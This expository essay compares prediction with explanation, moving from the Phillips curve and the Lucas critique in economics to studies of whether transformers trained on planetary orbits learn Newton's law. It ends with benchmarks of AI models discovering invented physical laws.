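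The reply works well for Einstein. Treating light as a fast particle that obeys Newton's law gives a bending of about 0.87 arcseconds at the sun's edge, while general relativity gives 1.75. Extending the familiar pattern would have given the wrong answer, so the principles must have contributed something. The reply works less well for Mendeleev. He found the table by looking for patterns in data, guided by little more than a belief that atomic weight was the natural order, and gallium fell in the middle of those patterns. By this standard, his famous prediction of gallium was mostly accommodation. If we accept that, it is not much of a criticism to say that a neural network's predictions are close to accommodation too.

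The reply also separates theories from networks too sharply, because people who train networks often build in knowledge of the subject. Pizzochero and Ratti, for example, randomly varied the brightness and colour of the images during training, which teaches a network to ignore these differences. Brightness and colour can both change when another hospital stains its slides differently. So the network's success at the second hospital may depend partly on a principle they supplied, and by their own reasoning that part of the success would count as prediction. Training the same network without the colour changes would show how large that part is.

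Pizzochero and Ratti do not think that, for practical purposes, confidence in a network should depend on whether its success is labelled prediction or accommodation. A network that had only learned the first hospital's stain could do well on that hospital's held-out slides, but it should do badly on slides from the second. They therefore treat correct answers under a distribution shift as better evidence that a network has learned to recognise cancer, even if those answers are mostly accommodation.

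## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Unlike chemical elements, people can change their behaviour when a government acts on a forecast. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve relating unemployment to wage growth in Britain, and it also matched data from decades he had not used to fit it. American economists then drew a similar curve and presented it as a menu of policy options. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman predicted that the curve would shift if governments used it that way, and in the 1970s it did. In 1976 Robert Lucas extended the argument to most of the models economists used to advise governments. Economists still disagree about how large these shifts are in practice.

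### Wages and unemployment in Britain

Phillips started from supply and demand. When few people are out of work, employers bid against one another and wages rise quickly, but when many are, wages fall only slowly because workers are reluctant to accept less than the going rate. He therefore expected the relationship between unemployment and wage growth to be a curve, steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment.

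To estimate it, Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, sorted the years from 1861 to 1913 into six groups by their unemployment rate and averaged the wage growth in each group. The curve through the six averages was

y = 9.638 x^(−1.394) − 0.900

where x is the percentage of workers unemployed and y is the percentage growth in wages that year. With 2% unemployment, wages grow by 2.8% a year. With 5.5%, they do not grow at all.

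Phillips then compared the curve with later years. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94%, at which the curve gives wage growth of −0.56% a year. The actual figure was −0.60%. The results after the Second World War were just as close in most years:

| Wage growth (%) | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.9 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
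| From the curve | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

He had explanations for the three years that fit poorly. In 1949 the trade unions were co-operating with a government policy of wage restraint. In 1951 and 1952 import prices had risen sharply after the devaluation of the pound and the outbreak of the Korean War, and his hypothesis had made an exception for such years from the start. The lower row also depends on a choice he made after seeing the data. The postwar points at first formed a loop around the curve, and they lay close to it only when he used the unemployment rate from seven months earlier.

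Even so, this was a much harder test than most fitted curves pass. Between 1913 and 1957 Britain went through two world wars and a depression, and one adjustable lag could not have produced such a close match by itself. Phillips, who called his conclusions "tentative", calculated that unemployment of a little under 2.5% would keep prices stable if productivity grew by 2% a year.

### A menu for policy

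Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, looked for a similar curve in American data. At first they saw "points all over the place". Leaving out the 1930s and the early years of the First World War, they found that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low, but that the relationship had shifted upwards in the 1940s and 1950s. They nevertheless drew a curve for prices, which they described as their best guess. On this curve, prices were stable at about 5.5% unemployment and rose by about 4.5% a year at 3% unemployment. In the caption, they called this a "menu of choice between different degrees of unemployment and price stability".

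They added that the menu described only the next few years, and that policy during that time might itself shift the curve. They also suggested that the curve might depend on people's memory of past inflation. Many readers overlooked the warning. According to Humphrey (1986), economists widely read the curve as a stable set of combinations from which a government could choose.

### Phelps and Friedman

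Phelps in 1967 and Friedman in a lecture published in 1968 argued that the curve left out expected inflation. Workers care about what their wages will buy. If everyone expects prices to rise by 5%, wages have to rise by 5% just to keep their purchasing power, so the same level of unemployment goes with faster wage growth than it did when people expected stable prices.

Friedman described what would happen if a central bank tried to hold unemployment at 3% when the economy could sustain only a higher rate, which he called the natural rate. The bank creates more money and spending rises. Firms can sell at higher prices but still pay wages that workers agreed to when they expected stable prices. Labour has become cheaper for firms, so they hire more people. Then workers notice that prices are rising and ask for higher wages. Once wages have caught up, firms have no reason to keep the extra workers,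 and unemployment returns to its old level, with higher inflation than before. The bank can hold unemployment at 3% only by making prices rise faster than people expect, year after year.

A simple version of the argument is

inflation = expected inflation + a × (natural rate − unemployment rate)

Suppose that a is 1, the natural rate is 5%, and people expect inflation to be the same as last year. If prices have been stable and the government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 10% in the tenth. If the government then lets unemployment go back to 5%, inflation stays at 10%.

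Annual figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show what happened next:

| | 1962 | 1965 | 1969 | 1971 | 1975 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (consumer prices, %) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Unemployment (%) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.8 |

Through the 1960s the economy moved roughly along Samuelson and Solow's curve, with unemployment falling as inflation rose. In the 1970s it left the curve. Unemployment was nearly the same in 1979 as in 1962, but inflation was more than ten percentage points higher. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, writes that the country first got only inflation, then inflation and unemployment together.

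Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which makes the 1970s an imperfect test of the original curve. Phillips had made an exception for jumps in import prices, so a defender of the curve could set aside the years that followed. The figures for 1971 are harder to dismiss, because inflation was already 4.4% with unemployment at 5.9%, two years before the oil shock. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, recount that economists soon added expected inflation to the curve, but at first estimated that it shifted the curve by less than the full amount of that expected inflation. The 1970s helped persuade them that Friedman was right about the size of the shift too.

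### Autonomy

Haavelmo had described the general problem in 1944 in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. He said that a relationship like his curve of a car's speed against how far the gas pedal is pressed has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relationship is more autonomous if it would hold under more of the possible structures of the economy.

Haavelmo also explained why past data can hide the problem. He distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular data set it accounts for. A factor with a large potential influence has no factual influence if it stayed constant throughout the data. An economist who fits a model to those data will see no need for the factor and leave it out, and the model will then fail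 when the factor changes.

Expected inflation fits this description well. Britain was on the gold standard from 1861 to 1913, and prices showed little lasting tendency to rise, so people had little reason to expect inflation. Phillips could leave expected inflation out and still fit the data closely. More data from the same period would not have revealed the omission.

For Haavelmo, a relationship's autonomy depends on whether it would hold under changes that could happen. A relationship can therefore persist in the data without being very autonomous, if the changes that would break it have not happened. He thought that identifying autonomous relationships required factual knowledge of the economy, not statistics alone, and he called it "an art".

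### Lucas's argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect economic models to have little autonomy. Governments at the time used models with many equations to predict next year's economy from policy and this year's economy. Economists estimated the numbers in the equations from past data. To compare two policies, they put each into the same equations and calculated the results.

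That procedure assumes that the numbers would stay the same under either policy. Lucas argued that they generally would not:

1. The equations describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect to happen, including what they expect governments to do.
3. Sensible expectations depend on the policy in force.
4. So when the policy changes, people decide differently, and the numbers in the equations change.

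One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by treating any credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Assuming an interest rate of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that comes and goes frequently would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. For a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one, the effect would be about 4.5 times as large.

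Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, ignored data from before 1947, and adjusted a constant when recent errors were all in one direction. These habits work when the coefficients drift slowly. But if the equations had described a fixed structure, older data would have improved the estimates. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could be used to compare policies.

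### Why the slope depends on policy

Lucas's model of the Phillips curve replaces unemployment with output, which is high when unemployment is low. Suppose a baker finds that bread is selling for 3% more than expected. Baking more is profitable if the price rose because people want more bread, but not if all prices, including those of flour and the baker's other purchases, have risen by 3%. The baker sees the price of bread at once but learns about prices in general only later, and so has to guess how much of the rise is specific to bread.

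The best guess depends on experience. Let τ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of movements in one product's price relative to other prices, and σ the typical size of surprises in the general price level. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of an unexpected price rise that the baker should attribute to bread is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose a firm raises output by β% for each 1% rise in what it believes its relative price to be. Averaged over many markets, the movements in relative prices cancel out, leaving

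output above normal (%) = βθ × (inflation − expected inflation)

The slope of the curve is therefore βθ. The number β depends on technology and on people's willingness to work more now and less later, so it should be fairly stable. But θ depends on σ, and more erratic monetary policy makes σ larger. With invented values of τ = 2% and β = 1, the slope falls like this:

| Monetary policy | σ (%) | Slope, βθ | Extra output from 3 points of surprise inflation (%) |
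|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Less steady | 2 | 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Erratic | 4 | 4/(16 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Very erratic | 6 | 4/(36 + 4) = 0.1 | 0.3 |

An economist living under the steady policy, with inflation averaging 2%, would find that output exceeds normal by 0.8 × (inflation − 2) percent. The formula would pass any held-out test for as long as the policy lasted. It would also hold under one kind of intervention. If the central bank unexpectedly produced 5% inflation in a single year, output would be 2.4% above normal, as the formula predicts.

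Suppose the government uses the formula to raise output by choosing 5% inflation every year. Once firms expect 5%, output returns to normal. If the government instead made large, unpredictable changes in inflation, firms would learn that a higher price for their product usually means higher prices everywhere, and the slope would fall from 0.8 towards 0.2 or 0.1.

### Evidence from 18 countries

Lucas had already tested this prediction in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973). He used data on 18 countries from the early 1950s to 1967 to estimate what share of an unexpected rise in total spending went into higher output instead of higher prices that year. In the United States, where spending grew fairly steadily, the share was 0.91. In Argentina and Paraguay, where spending was very erratic, it was 0.011 and 0.022.

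The contrast is large, but it rests on two countries. Lucas admitted that the sample provided only two "points", one volatile and one stable. Among the other 16 countries, the pattern is hard to see. Spending was more erratic in Canada than in Sweden, yet the share was 0.76 in Canada and 0.29 in Sweden. Keynesian economists later explained the contrast differently. Changing prices takes effort, so firms do it more often when average inflation is high, and a rise in spending then feeds into prices sooner.

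Either explanation supports Lucas's more general point, because the curve's slope depends on policy whether the baker's confusion or frequent price changes flatten it. Price changes depend on policy because policy largely determines average inflation. The choice of explanation still matters for predicting the new slope. For example, a policy of high but perfectly steady inflation would leave the slope unchanged in Lucas's model but reduce it on the Keynesian account.

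### How large the effect is

The critique shows that a model can fail when policy changes, but not how large the error will be. Christopher Sims questioned whether structural models were a better alternative, arguing in 1980 that they relied on "incredible" assumptions about which variables affect which. He proposed vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable from the recent values of all of them and makes as few such assumptions as possible. He later argued that most policy decisions continue an existing pattern of behaviour, so people would have little reason to change their expectations and the fitted relationships should mostly hold.

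Leeper and Zha (2003) turned this into a check that a central bank can run before acting. Their "modesty statistic" compares the direct effects of a proposed policy with the usual past variation. If the effects are unusually large, the policy may change what people expect, and the forecast is likely to be poor. They found that many of the decisions the US Federal Reserve's policy committee routinely faces are modest in this sense, although they can noticeably change the forecast. The check cannot prove that a modest policy is safe, since even a small step might convince people that the rules have changed.

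Attempts to find the instability in data have often failed. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique in them. They also reported relationships that stayed the same while the processes driving their inputs changed, including one for the demand for money in Britain. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, compared models that include people's expectations of the future with models that use only past values. Some of the models with expectations were less stable when monetary policy changed and fitted the data less well. They should have been more stable if the critique mattered in practice.

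There are two reasons not to conclude that Lucas was wrong. Glenn Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002) shows that, in plausible models where people look ahead, the changes in US policy over recent decades were too small to alter the fitted relationships much. Tests would therefore have found little even if the critique was correct. Lubik and Surico argued in 2006 that the tests are also weak. A change in policy can alter the size of the random errors as well as the relationships, and standard tests that ignore the change in the errors often miss the change in the relationships.

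Economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which start from assumptions about what households and firms want and what technology allows. Their parameters describe things like people's patience, which a central bank should not be able to change. But Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, finds that most of the estimated parameters drift over time. This may not mean that people's patience changed. If a model leaves out something important, its estimated parameters can absorb the effects of the omission and then move when policy does. A model with an explanatory form may therefore be no more autonomous than a fitted curve. Testing it across a change in policy can show whether it is.

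### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

US inflation rose from 1.2% in 2020 to 8.0% in 2022, then fell to 4.1% in 2023. Unemployment averaged 3.6% in both 2022 and 2023, so no fixed curve that depends on unemployment alone can match both years.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2023 that the curve becomes much steeper when there are more job vacancies than unemployed people, as there were in 2022. Inflation could then fall a long way as vacancies declined, without many people losing their jobs. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, also in 2023, attributed most of the initial rise in inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods, with the tight labour market contributing more later. Phillips's 1958 paper already contained a little of each account, since its curve was steepest at low unemployment and it made an exception for surges in import prices.

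Expectations may also explain why this fall in inflation came with less unemployment than the one in the early 1980s. Between 1980 and 1983 inflation fell from 13.5% to 3.2%, while unemployment rose from 7.1% to 9.6%. By 1980 Americans had lived through more than a decade of high inflation and had reason to expect more, whereas by 2022 they had lived through decades of low inflation, and surveys showed that their long-term expectations had risen only a little. On Friedman's account, the second fall should therefore have caused fewer job losses. But shortages were also easing in 2023, which would have lowered inflation whatever people expected, so the episode does not show how much of the difference came from expectations.

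## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Physicists know the law that produces planetary orbits, and planets, unlike workers and firms, do not react to forecasts. Orbits are therefore a good test of whether a neural network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of using Newton's law when they adapted it to new tasks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to how the network received positions and how much of each orbit's history it received. After changing both, they could read the force of gravity from inside a similar network, but its forecasts became less accurate.

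### Ten million solar systems

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Many researchers hope that such a network will acquire a world model, a compact description of the states and rules that generate the data. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer the same way, with planetary positions in place of words.

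The model was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters. Its training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars' masses varied tenfold, and the orbits had shapes like those of known planets around other stars. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. A transformer processes separate symbols, called tokens, so each axis was divided into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide, each with its own token. With two coordinates per position, the data totaled 20 billion tokens.

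The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems from the same simulator. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A planet moves little in a week, so even a baseline that repeats the last position does fairly well. For predictions one step ahead, the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller. These results are impressive, but they cover only held-out data from the same simulator.

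### The inductive bias probe

Any small set of examples is consistent with many rules, so a learning method must prefer some rules to others. This preference is its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements from an orbit will try rules that depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a Newtonian world model should do the same. Their inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

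1. Choose a world model to test for. It assigns a state to each input. For a sequence of moves in a board game, for example, the state is the position on the board.
2. Make many small data sets that pair inputs with invented outputs. The outputs can follow any rule, provided that they depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set, which means continuing its training briefly on those examples.
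4. Give the copies new inputs, and check whether their answers also depend only on the state.

When there are finitely many states and each output is 0 or 1, the probe gives two scores. One measures how often the network gives the same output for inputs in the same state, and the other measures how often it gives different outputs for inputs in different states.

A toy example has a row of squares and a counter that starts on square 1. Input A is "right", which ends on square 2. Input B is "right, right, left", which also ends on square 2. Input C is "right, right", which ends on square 3. Each data set labels squares 2 and 3 with a 0 or a 1. One learner goes by the square where the counter ends. Another goes only by the last move, and has come to link "left" with square 2's label and "right" with square 3's. Their answers are:

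| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | Going by the square (A, B, C) | Going by the last move (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

A and B should always get the same answer, and they do in all four rows for the first learner but in only two for the second. C should often get a different answer from A and from B, and it does in four of the eight comparisons for the first learner and two for the second. The first learner cannot do better than four, because the two squares have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. We need both scores because a learner that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

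Orbits have infinitely many states, so Vafa and colleagues used a continuous version of their test. They made 100 data sets of 100 examples, in which each output was a weighted sum of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then compared the fine-tuned transformers with an "oracle", a simple model that received those quantities directly. The transformers should have given similar outputs for states that the oracle treated as similar, but they often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

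This test was harder than it looks, because a planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion. No network could work out that mass from the path of a light planet around a heavy star, yet the oracle received it. Vafa and colleagues also ran a version that avoids most of this problem. They trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the motions, and gave it two of the correct outputs for each sequence it had to complete. The results were still poor.

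The probe is also limited because it tests for one particular description of the orbits, and a rule that is simple in one description can be complicated in another. A network that stored the shape of each ellipse and the planet's place on it could forecast the orbit perfectly, but a weighted sum of positions and velocities might be hard for it to learn. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to specify the description in advance.

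### Five laws of gravity

The force test is easier to interpret. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the force at the rest. They scaled the forces separately for each planet, so the transformer did not need the masses. It only had to learn that the force points at the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The forces it predicted often had the wrong direction and strength. An oracle given the true state did well with the same data by copying the answers from the two most similar examples.

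They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. Symbolic regression is a computer search through formulas. The program combines variables, constants and operations in many ways, and looks for a formula that is both short and close to the data. Here the variables were the two masses and the distance r, and the operations included addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies:

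| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not include the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on the oracle's answers, so neither the search nor the amount of data can explain the failure.

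Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it does not use Newton's law. All five samples came from the answers of one fine-tuned network, and a search that allows sines of sines can fit a formula to almost any scatter of points. The search may therefore have overfit the same disorderly answers in five different ways.

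### Othello and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two problems with a finite number of states. One was a row of up to five squares, like the toy example. The other was Othello, where two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The networks were given only lists of moves, not the board. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time.

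The probe scores were much less impressive. The table includes an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

| | Five squares: respects state | Five squares: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
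| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training the transformer on millions of Othello games did not raise either score. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, to find out what the transformer had learned instead. The networks often got the colour of some discs wrong, but the incorrect board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

This suggested that the networks group positions by which moves are legal next. In the row of five squares, a counter on square 2, 3 or 4 can move either way, so those squares have the same legal moves. The probe confirmed the pattern. When two Othello positions differed, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling them apart if their legal moves also differed, and 0.46 if their legal moves were the same. All five kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues tested showed a gap in the same direction. This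 makes sense because training rewarded the networks only for predicting the next move.

A network with a low probe score may still have learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to predict which player had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on games was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one that was not, although its probe scores were no better. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks, with correlations from about 0.46 to 0.97. But they omit the signs of the correlations, and their published scores imply the opposite. Across all ten networks, five trained on games and five not, a higher value of the ratio that combines the two probe scores went with worse results.

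In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on the large language models o3 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google). For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise Newton's law without being told to look for a law. The law was surely in their training data, and the test shows only that they did not apply it here.

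### How the network sees space

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the question was whether AI had yet moved from predictions to world models, not whether it could. Liu and colleagues asked what had prevented AI from doing so.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network represents the bins into which each coordinate is divided. Each of a coordinate's 7,000 bins has its own token, which starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so the tokens for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn which bins are close together. To test how well it had, they took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a weighted sum of each token's numbers that would give its true coordinate. The best one had an R² of 0.86. This was enough to locate a planet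 roughly, but points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Unless the network stores distances more accurately in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, it will struggle to learn a force that depends on them.

Fewer bins or more data produce a better map. For a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

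where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because bins round every prediction to one of a fixed set of values, which limits the buildup of errors. In a long forecast, the network uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors can grow until the forecast planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict accurately from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data they tried.

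### Two steps of history or a hundred

These changes improved the forecasts but did not produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to restrict how far back the network could look. For a short time step, the laws of motion give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet orbits its star in a circle of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts it by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, towards the star, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the true next position to three decimal places. So a network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without calculating something very close to the force, but one that sees 100 can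 instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with both amounts of history and tried to read several quantities from their internal numbers, again using weighted sums:

| | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps of history | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 steps of history | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Networks with an intermediate amount of history fell in between. The values of 0.9 show that such readings can be fairly accurate even when a network relies mainly on something else, so the argument depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.999.

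The Keplerian network made the better forecasts. An ellipse fitted to many points averages out their errors, whereas an error in one of only two points affects every later prediction. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one without the force. The ellipse is not wrong, nor is it overfitted, which is the usual worry with complex fits, so its forecasts would still be better on any number of new orbits from the same simulator.

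Whether the Keplerian network understands the orbits depends on what counts as understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's move from tables of observed angles to one compact geometric model as a gain in understanding. On Woodward's account, the ellipse explains much less than the force does, because we can't use it to work out, for example, how the orbit would change if the star lost half its mass.

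Finding the force inside a network does not show that the network would answer such questions correctly either. Liu and colleagues did not test theirs under changed conditions. They speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism could handle situations far outside its training data that a curve-fitter could not.

There is reason to doubt this for the network they built, because all its training orbits went around stars of the same mass. If the star in the example above were twice as heavy, a planet that had passed through the same two points would go next to about (0.940, 0.199). But the network would receive the same two positions as before, so it would give the same answer, (0.980, 0.199). Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it. A third position would show that, because a stronger pull bends the path more. So the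 network with the Newtonian force would fail under one of the simplest distribution shifts, a change in the star's mass, while a network given more past positions could in principle adjust to it. Two positions would also not have been enough for the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, in which the stars' masses varied.

A network can also forecast new systems even when no one has found a law inside it. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports on small transformers, each trained on one system of differential equations and then used to forecast a different one. Across 100 pairs of systems, the transformers could beat simple baselines, such as predicting the average value, on systems they had not been trained on. Those baselines are a modest standard, but a network that had only memorised the behaviour of its training system would not have beaten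 them.

### Physics as part of the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested a similar transformer under changed conditions. They kept the 7,000 bins but trained on only 100,000 systems, each with a star and one planet. They then compared several ways of adding physics. One made the network also estimate the planet's angular momentum during training. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is why a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Another described each planet's position relative to its star. A third added a component that calculates with the distances and relative motion between bodies. In the table, "drift" is how far the forecast orbit's angular momentum departed from its starting value.

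| Version | Average squared error in position (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Estimates angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions and distances between bodies | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The plain version's error varied widely between training runs, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain. The last two rows show that a more accurate model can be less physically consistent: the version with the smallest position error was worse at keeping angular momentum constant than the version that used relative positions alone.

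Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to predict forces from 25 examples per orbit. They scored the predicted direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.34. The best version, which used relative positions and also learned to predict how its internal description of each body would change, averaged 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the averages fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

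The extra structure helped under the new conditions, although the comparison uses only one training run of each network. But even a score of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. The force always points at the star, whatever the star's mass, so a network that had learned this would have scored 1 in every case.

### Networks that produce equations

Researchers had already recovered Newton's law from orbits, using a network with much more physics built in. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies in the real solar system, including the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Its graph network treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. A small neural network calculates a push or pull along every link. The program adds up the pushes and pulls on each body and divides by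 a number specific to that body to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the small network and these numbers together until the accelerations match the data.

This design contains Newton's second law, since acceleration is force divided by mass, and Newton's third law, since the two bodies in a pair always pull on each other equally. The masses, and how the force depends on mass and distance, still had to be found.

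Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the small network alone. The program tried more than 100 million formulas, scoring each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra length, and the best was Newton's law of gravitation. When they replaced the small network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The errors were largest for bodies such as Mercury, Venus and the smallest moons, whose masses barely affect the other orbits in the data.

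The formula was also more accurate than the network it came from. The network's forecasts drifted away from the true orbits after several months, while the formula with the new masses did as well as Newton's law with the true masses over three years of data not used in training. The program had fitted the formula to the network's answers rather than to the planets, but the network's errors followed no simple rule, so a search for short formulas left them out. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should apply at any scale, even to galaxies, while the network is reliable only for inputs like those in its training data.

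The right formula was easier to recognise because everybody already knew it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how an earlier version of the method, applied to a detailed simulation of dark matter, produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. A new formula like this is still a predictive fit until someone explains why it holds or tests it under conditions the simulation did not cover.

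### Worlds with invented laws

Today's large language models can recite Newton's law, so researchers now use invented laws to test whether a model can discover one. In these tests the model usually chooses its own experiments, which a network trained on recorded orbits cannot do.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models in 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, forces that change over time and extra dimensions. A model places particles, receives data on how they move and finally submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts new paths. To pass a world, it needs an accurate program and a nearly complete explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 36%, even though GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction error of the 11 models tested.

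Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had similar average scores for explanation, 0.61 and 0.59, and the judge was another Claude model. The stronger evidence that predictions can improve without better explanations comes from varying the number of experiments. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving, but its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting the law's parameters, which is also how astronomers treated epicycles.

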